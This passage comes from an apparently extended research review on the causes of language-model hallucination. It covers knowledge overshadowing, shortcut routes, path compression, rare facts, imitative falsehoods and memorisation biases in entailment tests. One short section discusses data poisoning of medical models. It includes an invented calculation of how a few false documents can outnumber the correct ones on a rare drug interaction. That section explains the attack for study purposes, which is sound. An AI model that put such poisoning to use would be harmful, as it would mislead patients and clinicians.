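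They then used the lines from the artificial sentences to predict errors after fine-tuning on invented facts in ordinary English. The predictions differed from the observed rates by 8.0% on average, which for a rate of 50% would mean predicting 46% or 54%. The tasks were simple, though. In one, the training set places five unrelated events in Dubai and a sixth in Istanbul, and the model tends to answer Dubai for all six. This tendency closely resembles the pattern–object heuristic that Elazar and colleagues tested.

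To check against a real corpus, Zhang and colleagues used OLMo-7B and its public training text, Dolma. All five prompts they report produced errors. Asked for outstanding black scientists, the model listed people who were white or Asian, and the corpus had 120,650 mentions of the more common condition and 15,204 of the rarer one. Asked for outstanding female AI scientists, it included Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, and the counts were 431 and 0. With no mentions of the rarer condition, P is undefined, and the model may have had no right answer to displace. Five prompts are also too few to show that the error rate follows a logarithm. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot accurately measure how popular a real-world fact is, because the same fact can be worded in so many ways.

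Their attempt to correct the errors provides better evidence of displacement. The method, called CoDA, masks one word of the question at a time to find a word that the model neglects. It then scores each possible answer as follows:

score = log p(answer | full question) − log p(answer | question with the word masked)

CoDA scores an answer highly if the neglected word makes it more likely. On artificial sentences with overshadowed answers, it raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 21.6% to 49.5% without further training. The model must therefore have stored many of the answers it had failed to give. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, LLaMA-2-7B's accuracy barely changed, from 56.0% to 56.3%. Either CoDA fails to detect the neglected word in ordinary questions, or overshadowing causes few of the errors on those questions.

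### Keys, tasks and shortcuts

A misleading association can arise without two nearly identical sentences. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* cites Sun and colleagues (2025), who trace hallucinations to subsequences of the prompt, which are selections of its words in their original order, with or without gaps. They argue that a model can hallucinate when the associations favouring a false answer outweigh those favouring the right one.

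*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* expresses this kind of competition in terms of keys and tasks. A key is a feature of the prompt that suggests what the prompt is about, and a task is what the model does in response. Suppose a user wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. The key "50 metres" leads to the task of choosing how to cover a short distance, and so to walking. The key "car wash" leads to the task of getting the car there, and so to driving. The starting weight of each route is its frequency in pre-training:

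π(key, task) = π(key) × π(task | key)

The first theorem says that, roughly,

P(shortcut answer) / P(correct answer) ≥ π(shortcut route) / π(correct route) × c

where c compares how strongly each route favours its own answer, and is at least 1 by assumption. If the short-distance route has a weight of 0.04 and the car-wash route 0.005 (invented figures), the model should be at least about eight times as likely to recommend walking.

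The result depends heavily on the assumption that the rest of the prompt does not change the balance between the two keys, so that only their frequencies decide it. The paper limits this assumption to keys that rarely appeared together in pre-training, because a model that has often seen both in the same text may have learned which one matters. A second theorem gives a minimum distance between the model's probabilities and the ideal ones when the model gives the shortcut answer a higher probability than the correct one. If the model puts the shortcut answer 0.5 above the correct one, and an ideal model would put the correct answer 0.85 above the shortcut, the distance is at least half the sum of these differences, or 0.675, on a scale from 0 to 1.

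The researchers built two sets of questions to test for such errors in GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and DeepSeek V3.2, all without web search. The first set has 2,925 questions about pairs of scientists with very similar Wikipedia profiles. Each question gives a description that fits both scientists, adds a fact that rules one out, and asks who is being described. For example, one description fits both Albert Einstein and Edward Witten until it adds that the person never won the Nobel Prize in Physics.

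Error rates ranged from 2.5% for Gemini to 37.2% for DeepSeek without extended reasoning. When the prompt included both profiles, no model exceeded 3.4%, and six of the eight model settings made no errors. The models could therefore compare the scientists when given the facts. To test whether they could also recall the facts, the researchers asked about each scientist separately, for example whether Einstein had won the prize. With little reasoning, Claude answered both questions correctly for 76% of the pairs, but still chose the wrong scientist in 19% of those pairs. These mistakes made up 61% of its errors. With more reasoning, its overall error rate fell from 23.9% to 6.2%.

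The separate questions have yes-or-no answers, so a model that guessed would get both right a quarter of the time. The 61% therefore probably overstates how often Claude had the knowledge it needed. Even so, missing knowledge alone does not easily explain the results.

These results are weaker evidence that frequency was the cause. If models tended to produce the names that appeared most often in their training data, they should have made more errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one. The researchers measured fame by the length, page views and external links of each scientist's Wikipedia page, and found fewer errors in these cases in every model setting. With more reasoning, GPT-5.2 made errors on 8.2% of questions when the wrong scientist was more famous, and on 13.5% of the others. The researchers suggest that the shortcut is an association between a person and a particular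 award, employer or field, rather than a preference for famous names. They could not test this because the models' training data is not public, so they could not count how often each association appears in it.

The second set has 500 everyday choices like the one about the car wash. The prompt contains the decisive information, so missing facts about the world are a less likely explanation for errors. Error rates were 3.6% for Gemini, 8.8% for GPT-5.2, 16.2% for Claude and 36.4% for DeepSeek. But the researchers designed both sets to provoke errors, so the rates do not measure how common such errors are in ordinary use.

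### Path reuse and path compression

In *When Do Hallucinations Arise?*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) ask at what point in training a false connection appears. They represent knowledge as a graph in which each node is a person or thing and each arrow a relation. If David is linked to John and John to Kim, a correct path from David to Kim goes through John.

They describe two kinds of failure. In path reuse, the prompt supplies some of the arrows and asks for a path that uses only those, but the model uses an arrow it remembers from other training examples. The resulting statement is unsupported by the prompt, though the arrow exists in the full graph. In path compression, the model has to give the path from memory and jumps straight from David to Kim. No such arrow exists, so this corresponds to a factual error.

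To study path reuse, Dai and colleagues generated almost four million training examples from parts of a ten-node graph and trained small transformers from scratch. Models trained on 20% of the examples first learned which arrows existed in the full graph, and only later learned to use only those in the prompt. Models trained on 0.1% never learned to do this reliably, however long they were trained. On this account, path reuse is a sign of too little training or too little variety in the training examples.

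Path compression appeared late in training. In graphs of 1,000 nodes, accuracy first rose almost to 100% and then fell. It dropped from 97.0% after 7 passes through the training data to 83.1% after 49 in a graph with 100 tightly linked communities, but only from 99.9% to 99.7% in one with 10 denser communities. The models tended to skip nodes with few outgoing arrows and jump to nodes with many, often in another community.

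Dai and colleagues attribute this to co-occurrence. Kim often appears shortly after David in the training paths, even though John stands between them. In their simplified model, the probability of the next name is a weighted mixture of one-step and two-step moves, with weights λ₁ and λ₂. If David has arrows to four people, John's probability is λ₁/4. Kim's is λ₂/4 multiplied by the chance that a random step from John leads to Kim, added up over everyone who connects David and Kim. The model therefore prefers Kim when

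λ₂/λ₁ > 1 / Σ (1/number of outgoing arrows)

where the sum covers all the people in between. If John is the only one and his only arrow leads to Kim, the model skips him as soon as λ₂ exceeds λ₁. If John has ten arrows, λ₂ must be more than ten times λ₁. This fits the finding that models skip nodes with few arrows. But Dai and colleagues did not measure these weights in the trained models, and their formula leaves out the destination of the path, which the real models were given.

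Dai and colleagues also tested whether path compression occurs in ordinary prose. Gemini wrote 80-word stories from paths through a graph of 500 invented people, and the researchers trained new models of 6 to 24 layers on them. They then compared the length of the chains of people in the stories the models generated with that of the true chains. The models kept the largest share of each chain early in training and then began to leave people out, even while the training penalty stayed low. A four-layer model trained on DocRED, a collection of real documents with a hand-made graph of the relations in them, showed a similar decline. Both tests used small models that overfitted limited text. Whether a large model develops the same shortcuts may depend on how often its corpus repeats the same chains.

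## Rare facts and repeated falsehoods in pre-training text

In most experiments on displaced answers, the training text contains every fact the model needs and no falsehoods. Ordinary corpora have gaps and mistakes. A fact may appear so rarely that a model doesn't learn it, or a falsehood may appear so often that the model learns it instead of the truth. A developer can make up for a rare fact by adding text about it or by giving the model a relevant document along with the question. But adding more web text won't get rid of a popular misconception, because the new text will probably repeat it.

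### Counting the documents about a fact

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured how a model's accuracy depends on the amount of relevant text in its corpus. They find this text with an entity linker, a program that matches names in text to entries in a database. For an example question about the city where the poet Dante was born, they count a document as relevant if the linker finds both Dante and Florence, the answer, in it. If a question names several people or things, they use the one that appears most often with the answer. They discard questions with no relevant documents, since a count of zero probably means that the linker made a mistake.

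Kandpal and colleagues, like Kang and Choi, counted documents that mention both subject and answer, but they use the count to estimate how often the corpus states the fact. To check the estimate, they read one of these documents for each of 300 TriviaQA questions. A third of the documents contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained some relevant information. A count of 30 therefore corresponds to about ten documents that give the answer.

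Accuracy rose steeply with the number of relevant documents in the pre-training text. BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered about 25% of TriviaQA questions that had around ten relevant documents, and more than 55% of those that had around 10,000. The GPT-Neo models showed the same trend.

The questions about rare facts were not too hard for the models to understand. Kandpal and colleagues compared the models with human annotators on a second set of questions, Natural Questions, and found that the annotators did best on the rarest facts. However, the annotators had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them, so their accuracy reflects how easy the answer was to find on the page. GPT-Neo models that also received a paragraph containing the answer are a fairer comparison, and they too did better on rare facts than on common ones.

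Kandpal and colleagues then tested whether the documents caused the correct answers. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a 305-gigabyte corpus of web pages. They then picked 100 TriviaQA questions from each band of relevant-document counts (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on), deleted all the documents relevant to those questions, and trained a new model on what was left. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents, but changed little on those that had few, because the original model had also done badly on them.

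The deletions removed about 30% of C4, so the second model trained for 30% fewer steps. A third model, trained on C4 with a random 30% deleted, would have shown how much of the fall was due to the shorter training. As in the experiment by Nadkarni and colleagues, the deletions removed statements of the fact along with the co-occurrence, so the result doesn't show which of the two mattered.

In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) used a measure of rarity that is easier to compute, the monthly page views of the subject's Wikipedia article. Their test, PopQA, has 14,000 questions about 16 kinds of facts. GPT-3 answered 35% correctly. On the 4,000 questions with the least popular subjects, GPT-3 scored 19%, and GPT-Neo models with 6 and 20 billion parameters scored 15% and 16%. Larger models did better mainly on popular subjects. Some of the correct answers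 were probably guesses, since a person's name can be a clue to their nationality, and "red" is often right when the question asks for a colour.

The two studies disagree about whether larger models help with rare facts. Kandpal and colleagues found that they help considerably. For questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, BLOOM's accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of its size. If that trend continued, matching human accuracy would take more than 10¹⁸ parameters, over five million times the size of BLOOM-176B. The paper's introduction gives 10¹⁵ as an example, so the extrapolation is very rough. Part of the disagreement may come from the questions. Kandpal and colleagues took theirs from Natural Questions, and Mallen and colleagues point out that this dataset mostly covers popular subjects. A little-mentioned fact about a famous person may be easier to learn than any fact about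 an obscure one.

Both studies found that looking up the answer helped most with rare facts. A GPT-Neo model with 2.7 billion parameters, given one retrieved Wikipedia paragraph, beat unaided GPT-3 on PopQA's 4,000 least popular questions. But retrieval sometimes made large models worse on popular subjects because the retrieved paragraph was misleading. Mallen and colleagues therefore had the models look up only the less popular subjects, which improved performance by up to 10%.

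### Rare facts in models from 2025 and 2026

These results describe models from the early 2020s. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Its method separates facts a model has not stored from facts it has stored but cannot recall.

One of their example facts is that the band Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club. To test whether a model has stored a fact, they give it the source text up to the point just before the answer. The model passes if it can either complete the sentence or answer a question about it, without extended reasoning. To test recall, they ask four questions without the source text. Two are about where Oasis first played, and two are about which band first played at the Boardwalk. The model has to pass all four. It answers each question eight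 times, and passes that question if more than half of the answers that can be marked right or wrong are right.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. However, such models failed to recall 26% to 34% of the facts without extended reasoning and 11% to 12% with it. The table compares Gemini 3 Pro's results for facts from the most and least viewed fifths of the Wikipedia pages.

| Gemini 3 Pro | Most viewed | Least viewed |
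|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Stored facts recalled without reasoning | 84.6% | 63.3% |
| Stored facts recalled with reasoning | about 96% | about 83% |

The scoring rules exaggerate these differences. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing each task or question, and the results are independent. It will pass at least one of two storage tasks 99% of the time, but all four recall questions only 66% of the time. Raising the chance to 95% raises recall to 81%, so a 5-point difference on each question becomes a 15-point difference in recall. The effect is smaller in practice because the real results for a single fact are not independent. Even when only the questions in the original direction count, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had stored, so the rules don't account for all the failures.

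A lack of training text, then, no longer explains most failures on these facts, since the model has usually learned the answer. Rarity still matters, because it makes a stored fact harder to recall. Smaller models still have large gaps in what they store. Gemma 3 with one billion parameters had not stored 85% of the facts, compared with 23% for the 27-billion-parameter version.

The result may not extend beyond Wikipedia, because even the least viewed facts in this test come from a source that developers are likely to prioritise in pre-training. Many facts are rarer. Some appear exactly once in a corpus, and the share of such facts (the singleton rate) is central to the statistical account. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) looks for test questions in text that the usual data filters reject, where different sources may give different verified accounts of the same fact. Longer answers are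 also weaker on rare subjects. In *Anchored Decoding* (2026), biographies written by Llama 3.1 70B were substantially less accurate for rarely mentioned people than for frequently mentioned ones.

### Falsehoods that people repeat

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) defines an imitative falsehood as a false answer that has a high likelihood given the model's training text. When GPT-3 multiplied 1,241 by 123 and got 14,812 (the answer is 152,643), it had not learned multiplication well enough, and better training should reduce such errors. But when it answered that cracking your knuckles a lot may lead to arthritis, it was repeating a false belief that is common in its training text. A model that predicts web text more accurately should repeat such beliefs more often.

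TruthfulQA has 817 questions that some people would answer falsely, on topics including health, law and conspiracy theories. The best model was GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters and a prompt that encouraged truthful answers. It was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a human participant. Larger models were generally less truthful. The largest model in the GPT-Neo family scored 17% lower than a model 60 times smaller.

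Part of this trend comes from the scoring. An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "No comment" is always truthful, and vague answers raise small models' scores. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model explained what a mirror is, which Lin and colleagues counted as true but uninformative. The largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck. However, larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, which compares the probabilities a model assigns to fixed true and false answers. On this version, a GPT-Neo model with 6 billion parameters scored 12% lower than one with 125 million, and no model did significantly better than chance.

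The questions were also selected to be difficult for GPT-3. Lin and colleagues wrote a first batch, removed those that the largest GPT-3 model consistently answered correctly, and kept the remaining 437. They then wrote another 380 without testing them. This could have favoured questions whose wording happened to confuse GPT-3, so they ran three checks:

- GPT-Neo models, which played no part in the selection, showed the same trend with size.
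- When Lin and colleagues changed one to three words to turn each question into ordinary trivia, larger models did better.
- When they reworded the questions without changing the meaning, the scores stayed about the same.

The checks make odd wording an unlikely explanation for most of the errors. They don't show directly that the models learned the falsehoods from their training text, because none of the checks measured how often a misconception appears there.

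Lin and colleagues predicted that fine-tuning and better prompts would help more than size alone. Models released shortly after the test did better but still scored far below humans. They included InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained with human feedback, and WebGPT, which could search the web. The finding that larger models did worse therefore applies mainly to models trained only to continue text.

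In *HALoGEN*, Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) later asked 14 models for scientific references supporting false claims, 817 from TruthfulQA and 963 from other sources. The right response was to decline. GPT-4 supplied references for 48% of the claims, and a third of those references did not exist. Size made almost no difference among the three Llama 2 models, which supplied references for 82%, 80% and 81% of the claims, from smallest to largest.

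### Adding false text on purpose

A more direct test is to add a known amount of false text to a corpus, train one model with it and one without, and compare their errors. Adding false text to harm a model is called data poisoning. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* warns that medical models are especially vulnerable to it because they learn mainly from public web and crowdsourced content, which an attacker can alter.

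Models can learn false statements from text, as they did with the capitals that Zhang, Li and Wu invented. But those models were trained on no true statements about Andoria, whereas pre-training text that includes false medical advice usually includes correct advice too.

The share of false text in the whole corpus can therefore be misleading. Suppose, using invented figures, that a corpus has ten million documents, 20 of which correctly describe a rare drug interaction, and an attacker adds 30 that deny it. The false documents make up 0.0003% of the corpus but 60% of the text on that interaction. If the model learned only from these 50 documents and matched their proportions, it would deny the interaction 60% of the time. For a common drug with 20,000 correct documents, the same 30 would make up about 0.15%. Gaps in the corpus can therefore add to the effect of falsehoods, since fewer false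 documents are enough to outnumber the correct ones. A useful experiment would report both shares, along with the change in errors on the affected topic.

### Tracing errors back to the corpus

Ravichander and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, starting with errors and searching corpora for their likely sources. They divide errors into three types:

- Type A: the correct fact was in the training text, but the model still got it wrong.
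- Type B: the training text contained the wrong fact, or contained a fact that is misleading out of context.
- Type C: the training text contained neither the correct fact nor the wrong one.

An error can be both type A and type B. For example, a corpus may contain news articles that give Barack Obama's birthplace as Hawaii and conspiracy websites that give it as Kenya.

The likely source of errors varied with the task. The table shows the main results and how Ravichander and colleagues tested whether a wrong fact was in the corpus.

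| Error | Evidence of a wrong fact in the corpus | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Importing a nonexistent software package | The package name appears | Found for 38% to 72% of names, depending on the model |
| Describing a meeting between people who never lived at the same time | Both people's names appear in one document | Seldom found |
| Giving the wrong college for a US senator | The college appears with the senator's name, and a sample of ten documents supports the claim | The correct college was often in the corpus |

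The percentages for software packages come from small samples. The lowest is 28 of 73 names for OLMo, and the highest is 21 of 29 for Llama 3 70B. These names show that type B errors can come from correct text. Some referred to a file in the programmer's own project, and others to part of a larger package or to a program in another language. For example, a model makes an error if it reproduces "import my_class" outside the project that contains the file my_class, even though the original line was correct.

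Some of the names may not be errors. Ravichander and colleagues looked up each name in the official index of Python packages and in Python's documentation, but they note that some packages have a different name in the index from the one used in code. For example, their list includes rest_framework, which is the correct name to use in code for the package that the index lists as djangorestframework.

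Accounts of impossible meetings are closer to pure fabrication. Ravichander and colleagues asked, for example, about the "famous meeting" between Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt, who died 25 years before Nietzsche was born. They examined 100 false accounts from each of three models and seldom found both names in the same pre-training document, so co-occurrence does little to explain these errors. The models more likely followed the request to describe a famous meeting.

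The corpus also explains little about many unsupported statements. Ravichander and colleagues examined 100 of them in summaries from the more reliable models. In 83% of cases the model had misrepresented something in the article, and in 17% it had added something from outside. The weaker OLMo model added outside material in 46% of the 50 cases they examined. For each addition that contained a checkable fact, they read ten relevant documents from OLMo's training text and found no source.

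### Why a match in the corpus does not prove a cause

A false answer's presence in the training text does not prove that the model copied it, because a large web corpus will contain many plausible falsehoods. The 38% to 72% match rate for package names would be more informative alongside the rate for equally plausible names that no model had produced. If half of those names also appeared in the corpus, the matches would be weak evidence of copying. A model could also have assembled a name such as "cryptomath" from familiar parts, without having learned it from the page where it appears.

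Only OLMo had a public training corpus, so the researchers searched C4 as a stand-in for the Llama models' training text and OpenWebText for that of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A match in either stand-in shows that the name was on the web, but not that the model was trained on text containing it.

A search for a false claim can also match text that denies it. For example, a search for the claim that coughing can stop a heart attack will also match medical websites that debunk it. Ravichander and colleagues point out that their search looks for facts as the model stated them, so it can miss text that only implies them. A corpus might include Nietzsche's and Watt's dates without ever stating that the two could not have met.

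Even if the model learned a false statement, that statement may not explain its answer. If the corpus also contains the correct fact, something must have led the model to give the wrong one, such as the relative popularity of the two answers or the wording of the question. Later training also matters. The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model went along with 27% of the questions about impossible meetings, while the 7- and 70-billion-parameter versions almost never did. Differences in their corpora are unlikely to explain this, because the models belong to the same family. Ravichander and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may explain why some models decline such questions more often.

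Establishing a cause requires changing the text and training again, as Kandpal and colleagues did for correct answers. For a false answer, researchers would train one model without the documents that assert it, keeping those that mention the same names without asserting it. They would train a comparison model with an equal amount of unrelated text deleted instead. If the error became less common only in the first model, the false statements would be a cause. If it remained equally common in both, something other than those statements must be able to produce it.

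## Memorised statements and word frequency in judgements about a given text

A model can also make errors when the user supplies a text that contains all the information it needs, because it may answer from what it learned in pre-training instead of from the text. McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) tested for this in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* by giving models a short statement, the premise, and asking whether a second statement, the hypothesis, follows from it. If it does, the premise entails the hypothesis.

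"Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks" describes two biases in LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B. A model shows attestation bias when it judges that a hypothesis follows from a premise because it remembers the hypothesis as true. It shows relative frequency bias when it judges that the hypothesis follows because its wording is more common than the premise's. A wrong "yes" in these tests is a statement the premise doesn't support, even when the hypothesis is true. Dai and colleagues found a similar failure, path reuse, in small models.

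### Random premises

Most of the experiments use Levy/Holt, a dataset in which the premise and the hypothesis mention the same two names and differ only in the words that connect them. McKenna and colleagues used 1,784 pairs from the part where entailment holds in only one direction. For example, defeating a team entails playing it, but not the reverse. The right answer is "yes" for half of the pairs. Each prompt began with four worked examples, because LLaMA and PaLM were close to chance without them.

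To find out which hypotheses a model remembered as true, the researchers showed it each hypothesis without the premise and asked whether it was true, false or unknown. They call a hypothesis attested if the model answers "true". They then replaced the connecting words in each premise with words from another premise about the same types of things. For example, "George Bush was the Governor of Texas", which entails "George Bush is a politician from Texas", became "George Bush resided in Texas". Most people who live in Texas are not politicians, so the right answer is now "no", although the hypothesis is still true. Every "yes" in this test therefore counts as an error.

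GPT-3.5 answered "yes" for 41.3% of the attested hypotheses and 18.8% of the others, so the error was 2.2 times as likely when the model had memorised the hypothesis as true. The ratio was 1.9 for LLaMA and 2.0 for PaLM. Telling GPT-3.5 to ignore whether the statements were true only lowered the two rates to 39.0% and 17.6%, and the ratio stayed the same.

Some of these apparent errors were correct answers. When the researchers inspected the new pairs by hand, they found that 9.6% of the random premises did entail the hypothesis, and they could not decide about another 3.8%. These pairs are unlikely to explain the whole difference between attested and unattested hypotheses. Suppose that half of the hypotheses were attested, that all the mislabelled pairs were among them, and that GPT-3.5 correctly answered "yes" to every one. If it answered "yes" to the other attested hypotheses as often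 as it did to unattested ones, its overall rate for attested hypotheses would be about 34%, still below the observed 41.3%.

A more serious problem is that attestation was measured by asking the model itself. A model that tends to agree with a certain kind of sentence will label it true when it stands alone and will also judge that it follows from a premise, so the two answers would be correlated even if memory played no part. The measure also cannot show that a sentence was in the training text, because a model may have inferred from other facts that Google owns YouTube. The test detects a preference for conclusions that the model labels true, whatever their origin.

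### Changing the names

In a second experiment, McKenna and colleagues kept the logic of each pair and changed the names. "India exports tons of rice" entails "India exports rice", and the same holds for any other exporter and product. They replaced the names with types ("location X", "food Y"), with real names from the rarest 5% in a collection of news text, or with names from the most common 5%. A model that relied only on the connecting words would give the same answers for all three versions. The table shows recall, the percentage of true entailments for which the model answered "yes".

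| Names in the pair | LLaMA-65B | GPT-3.5 | PaLM-540B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.4 | 92.3 | 76.2 |
| Types | 66.9 | 75.7 | 50.8 |
| Rare names | 63.8 | 66.5 | 58.7 |
| Common names | 53.7 | 55.3 | 52.4 |

McKenna and colleagues conclude that a model uses names as an index to look up memorised statements. Without the original names, it has no memory to support a "yes".

GPT-3.5's precision, the share of its "yes" answers that were right, rose from 62.4% with the original names to 68.8% with common ones, so the fall in recall does not mean that it became much worse at telling entailments from other pairs. Since half of the pairs are true entailments, the precision and recall figures imply that it wrongly said "yes" to about 56% of the other pairs with the original names, but only about 25% with common names. The original names made it more likely to say "yes" whether or not the hypothesis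 followed. This fits attestation bias well, but it also means that much of the 92.3% recall with the original names did not reflect good reasoning.

The difference between rare and common names is harder to interpret. Kandpal and colleagues found that frequent mentions of a subject help a model reproduce facts about it, yet here all three models had lower recall with common names than with rare ones. McKenna and colleagues infer that too much exposure to a name makes it harder for a model to draw new conclusions about it. But random names also produce odd statements, such as "Helsinki exports tons of Granny Smith". A model trained on a lot of text about Helsinki can identify this as probably false, but it may have no basis for judging the same claim about an obscure place. Common names may therefore lower recall because the model rejects conclusions that conflict with its training text, which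 would be the same bias in the other direction.

The effect was also weaker on RTE-1, an older entailment test with longer and more varied sentences. GPT-3.5's recall fell from 96.5% to 80.5% with common names, but PaLM's fell only from 84.0% to 82.0%, and LLaMA's stayed about the same.

### Word frequency as a clue

The second bias comes from word frequency rather than memory of particular facts. Specific words tend to be rarer than general ones, and a specific statement usually entails a more general one. For example, sprinting entails running, and "run" is the more common word. A model could therefore often get the direction of entailment right by outputting "yes" whenever the hypothesis has the more common wording. This rule correctly predicts that "Whiskey consists chiefly of alcohol" entails "Whiskey contains alcohol", but it doesn't depend on what the sentences mean.

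McKenna and colleagues estimated frequencies from Google N-grams, which counts phrases in books, for the years 1950 to 2019. They ignored names and left out the third of the premise-hypothesis pairs in which the two frequencies were closest. They then repeated the random-premise test with names replaced by types, so that the models could have memorised almost none of the statements. GPT-3.5 labelled only two of these hypotheses true. Compared with pairs in which the premise had the more common wording, pairs in which the hypothesis did were 1.6 times as likely to get a wrong "yes" from LLaMA, 1.8 times from GPT-3.5 and 2.0 times from PaLM. With the original names, the models made more errors overall, but frequency had a smaller effect.

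Word frequencies in books are a rough guide to those in the web text these models trained on, but random errors in the frequencies would mostly hide an effect and are unlikely to create one. The mislabelled pairs are a bigger concern here than in the attestation test. General statements follow from more premises than specific ones, so the accidental entailments are probably concentrated among hypotheses with common wording, and some of the extra "yes" answers would then be correct.

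### When memory gives the wrong answer

The two biases often lead to the right answer, which can inflate test scores. "Google bought YouTube" entails "Google owns YouTube", and a model that has only memorised the second statement will get this pair right. The reverse entailment fails even though "Google bought YouTube" is also true, because owning a company does not imply having bought it. McKenna and colleagues compared pairs where memorisation leads to the right answer with pairs where it leads to the wrong one. Their score summarises precision and recall over all confidence thresholds, rescaled so that 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

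| Model | Memory is right | Memory is wrong | Memory is right, types for names | Memory is wrong, types for names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 65.5 | 8.1 | 52.1 | 34.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 85.0 | 10.8 | 67.1 | 18.8 |
| PaLM-540B | 79.1 | 31.5 | 58.1 | 46.6 |

GPT-3.5 judged entailment well when what it had memorised matched the right answer, and little better than chance when it did not. Replacing the names with types narrowed this gap in all three models. Splitting the pairs by word frequency instead gave much smaller gaps, about 10 points with the original names and 13 to 20 with types.

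To check whether the gaps came from quirks in how each model answered the attestation question, the researchers repeated the comparison using a majority vote of the three models. The gap grew slightly for LLaMA and PaLM but shrank for GPT-3.5, from 74.2 to a still large 47.3 points. Over a third of GPT-3.5's gap may therefore have come from such quirks, though the vote could also be a worse measure of what GPT-3.5 remembered. On RTE-1, however, PaLM's gap was only 3.7 points, so large models do not always show this collapse when judging entailment.

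### Does pre-training cause the biases?

McKenna and colleagues attribute both biases to pre-training because all three models showed them. LLaMA and PaLM had only been pre-trained, while OpenAI had also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to follow instructions and trained it with human feedback. This is good evidence that the biases can arise without fine-tuning, but much weaker evidence about whether fine-tuning changes them, because the three models also differ in size, training text and design. GPT-3.5 had the largest gap in the table above, which could be due to its fine-tuning or to any of these other differences.

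Comparing the same model before and after later training is a better test. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) does this as part of a study of 31 models that repeats and extends 2023 work by Yu and colleagues. The prompts state a falsehood and then ask about it, as in "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland?" The model can repeat London from the prompt or give Warsaw from memory. Across six kinds of facts, later training lowered the rate of answers from memory by 12.7 percentage points in the Qwen3 models. In the Ministral-3 models, training to follow instructions raised the rate by 20.9 points, whereas training to reason lowered it by 5.0. Pre-training supplies the remembered answer, but later training can make a model more or less likely to use it.

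*Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) cites work by Goyal and colleagues in which fine-tuning a model on examples it could answer without the supplied text made it rely more on memory. To counter this, the paper trains on documents that contradict what the model has memorised.

Cheng, Wang and Steedman (2025), in *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference*, found that fine-tuning strengthened the relative frequency bias. They fine-tuned four models on a collection of entailments and split Levy/Holt into pairs for which relying on word frequency gives the right answer and pairs for which it gives the wrong one.

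| Model | Frequency is right, before | Frequency is wrong, before | Frequency is right, after | Frequency is wrong, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 65.3 | 57.2 | 83.6 | 58.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.0 | 61.7 | 85.2 | 62.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 84.3 | 70.6 | 85.3 | 69.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 73.5 | 65.0 | 80.8 | 62.2 |

Nearly all the improvement was on pairs where the frequency rule works, probably because the fine-tuning data follow the rule closely. In that data, the hypothesis's wording was on average almost six times as frequent as the premise's in true entailments, while the premise's wording was more frequent in the other pairs. Three other entailment datasets showed the same pattern, though much more weakly in two.

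Cheng, Wang and Steedman also looked up pairs of specific and general verbs, such as "whisper" and "talk", in the dictionary database WordNet. The general verbs were about three times as frequent on average, so frequency is a fair clue to how general a word is. Models may be responding to generality itself, in which case some of the apparent frequency bias would be a crude but partly sensible judgement about meaning. The pairs for which frequency gives the wrong answer may also be harder for other reasons, such as unusual wording.

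### Do reasoning models still show the biases?

The last model in the table is a small reasoning model, a Llama model that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of its larger model R1. Before the extra fine-tuning, it scored 8.5 points lower when word frequency pointed to the wrong answer, compared with 12.3 points lower for the ordinary Llama 3 model of the same size. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Neutralizing Bias in LLM Reasoning using Entailment Graphs*, ran the random-premise test on the same four models and found that attestation bias persisted in the reasoning model. Both biases are therefore present in at least one small reasoning model, but neither study tested a large one.

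In that study, reasoning step by step before answering reduced attestation bias, as did fine-tuning on counterfactual examples, in which the conclusion follows from the premise but need not be true, so remembering facts doesn't help. Cheng, Wang and Steedman used the same kind of data in the experiment above. Fine-tuning to reduce attestation bias can therefore strengthen frequency bias, unless the developer also balances the frequencies in the training pairs.

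In *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) try to exploit attestation bias instead of removing it. They have a model rewrite the premise as several alternatives that it remembers as true. They then ask about entailment for each new version and combine the answers.

Larger reasoning models do well on a related test. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, used 1,280 syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion. From "All canines are cats" and "All canines are dogs" it follows that some dogs are cats, although the conclusion is false. People also tend to accept arguments with believable conclusions. To measure this in models, Bertolazzi and colleagues calculate a content effect:

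content effect = ½ × [(valid, true − valid, false) + (invalid, false − invalid, true)]

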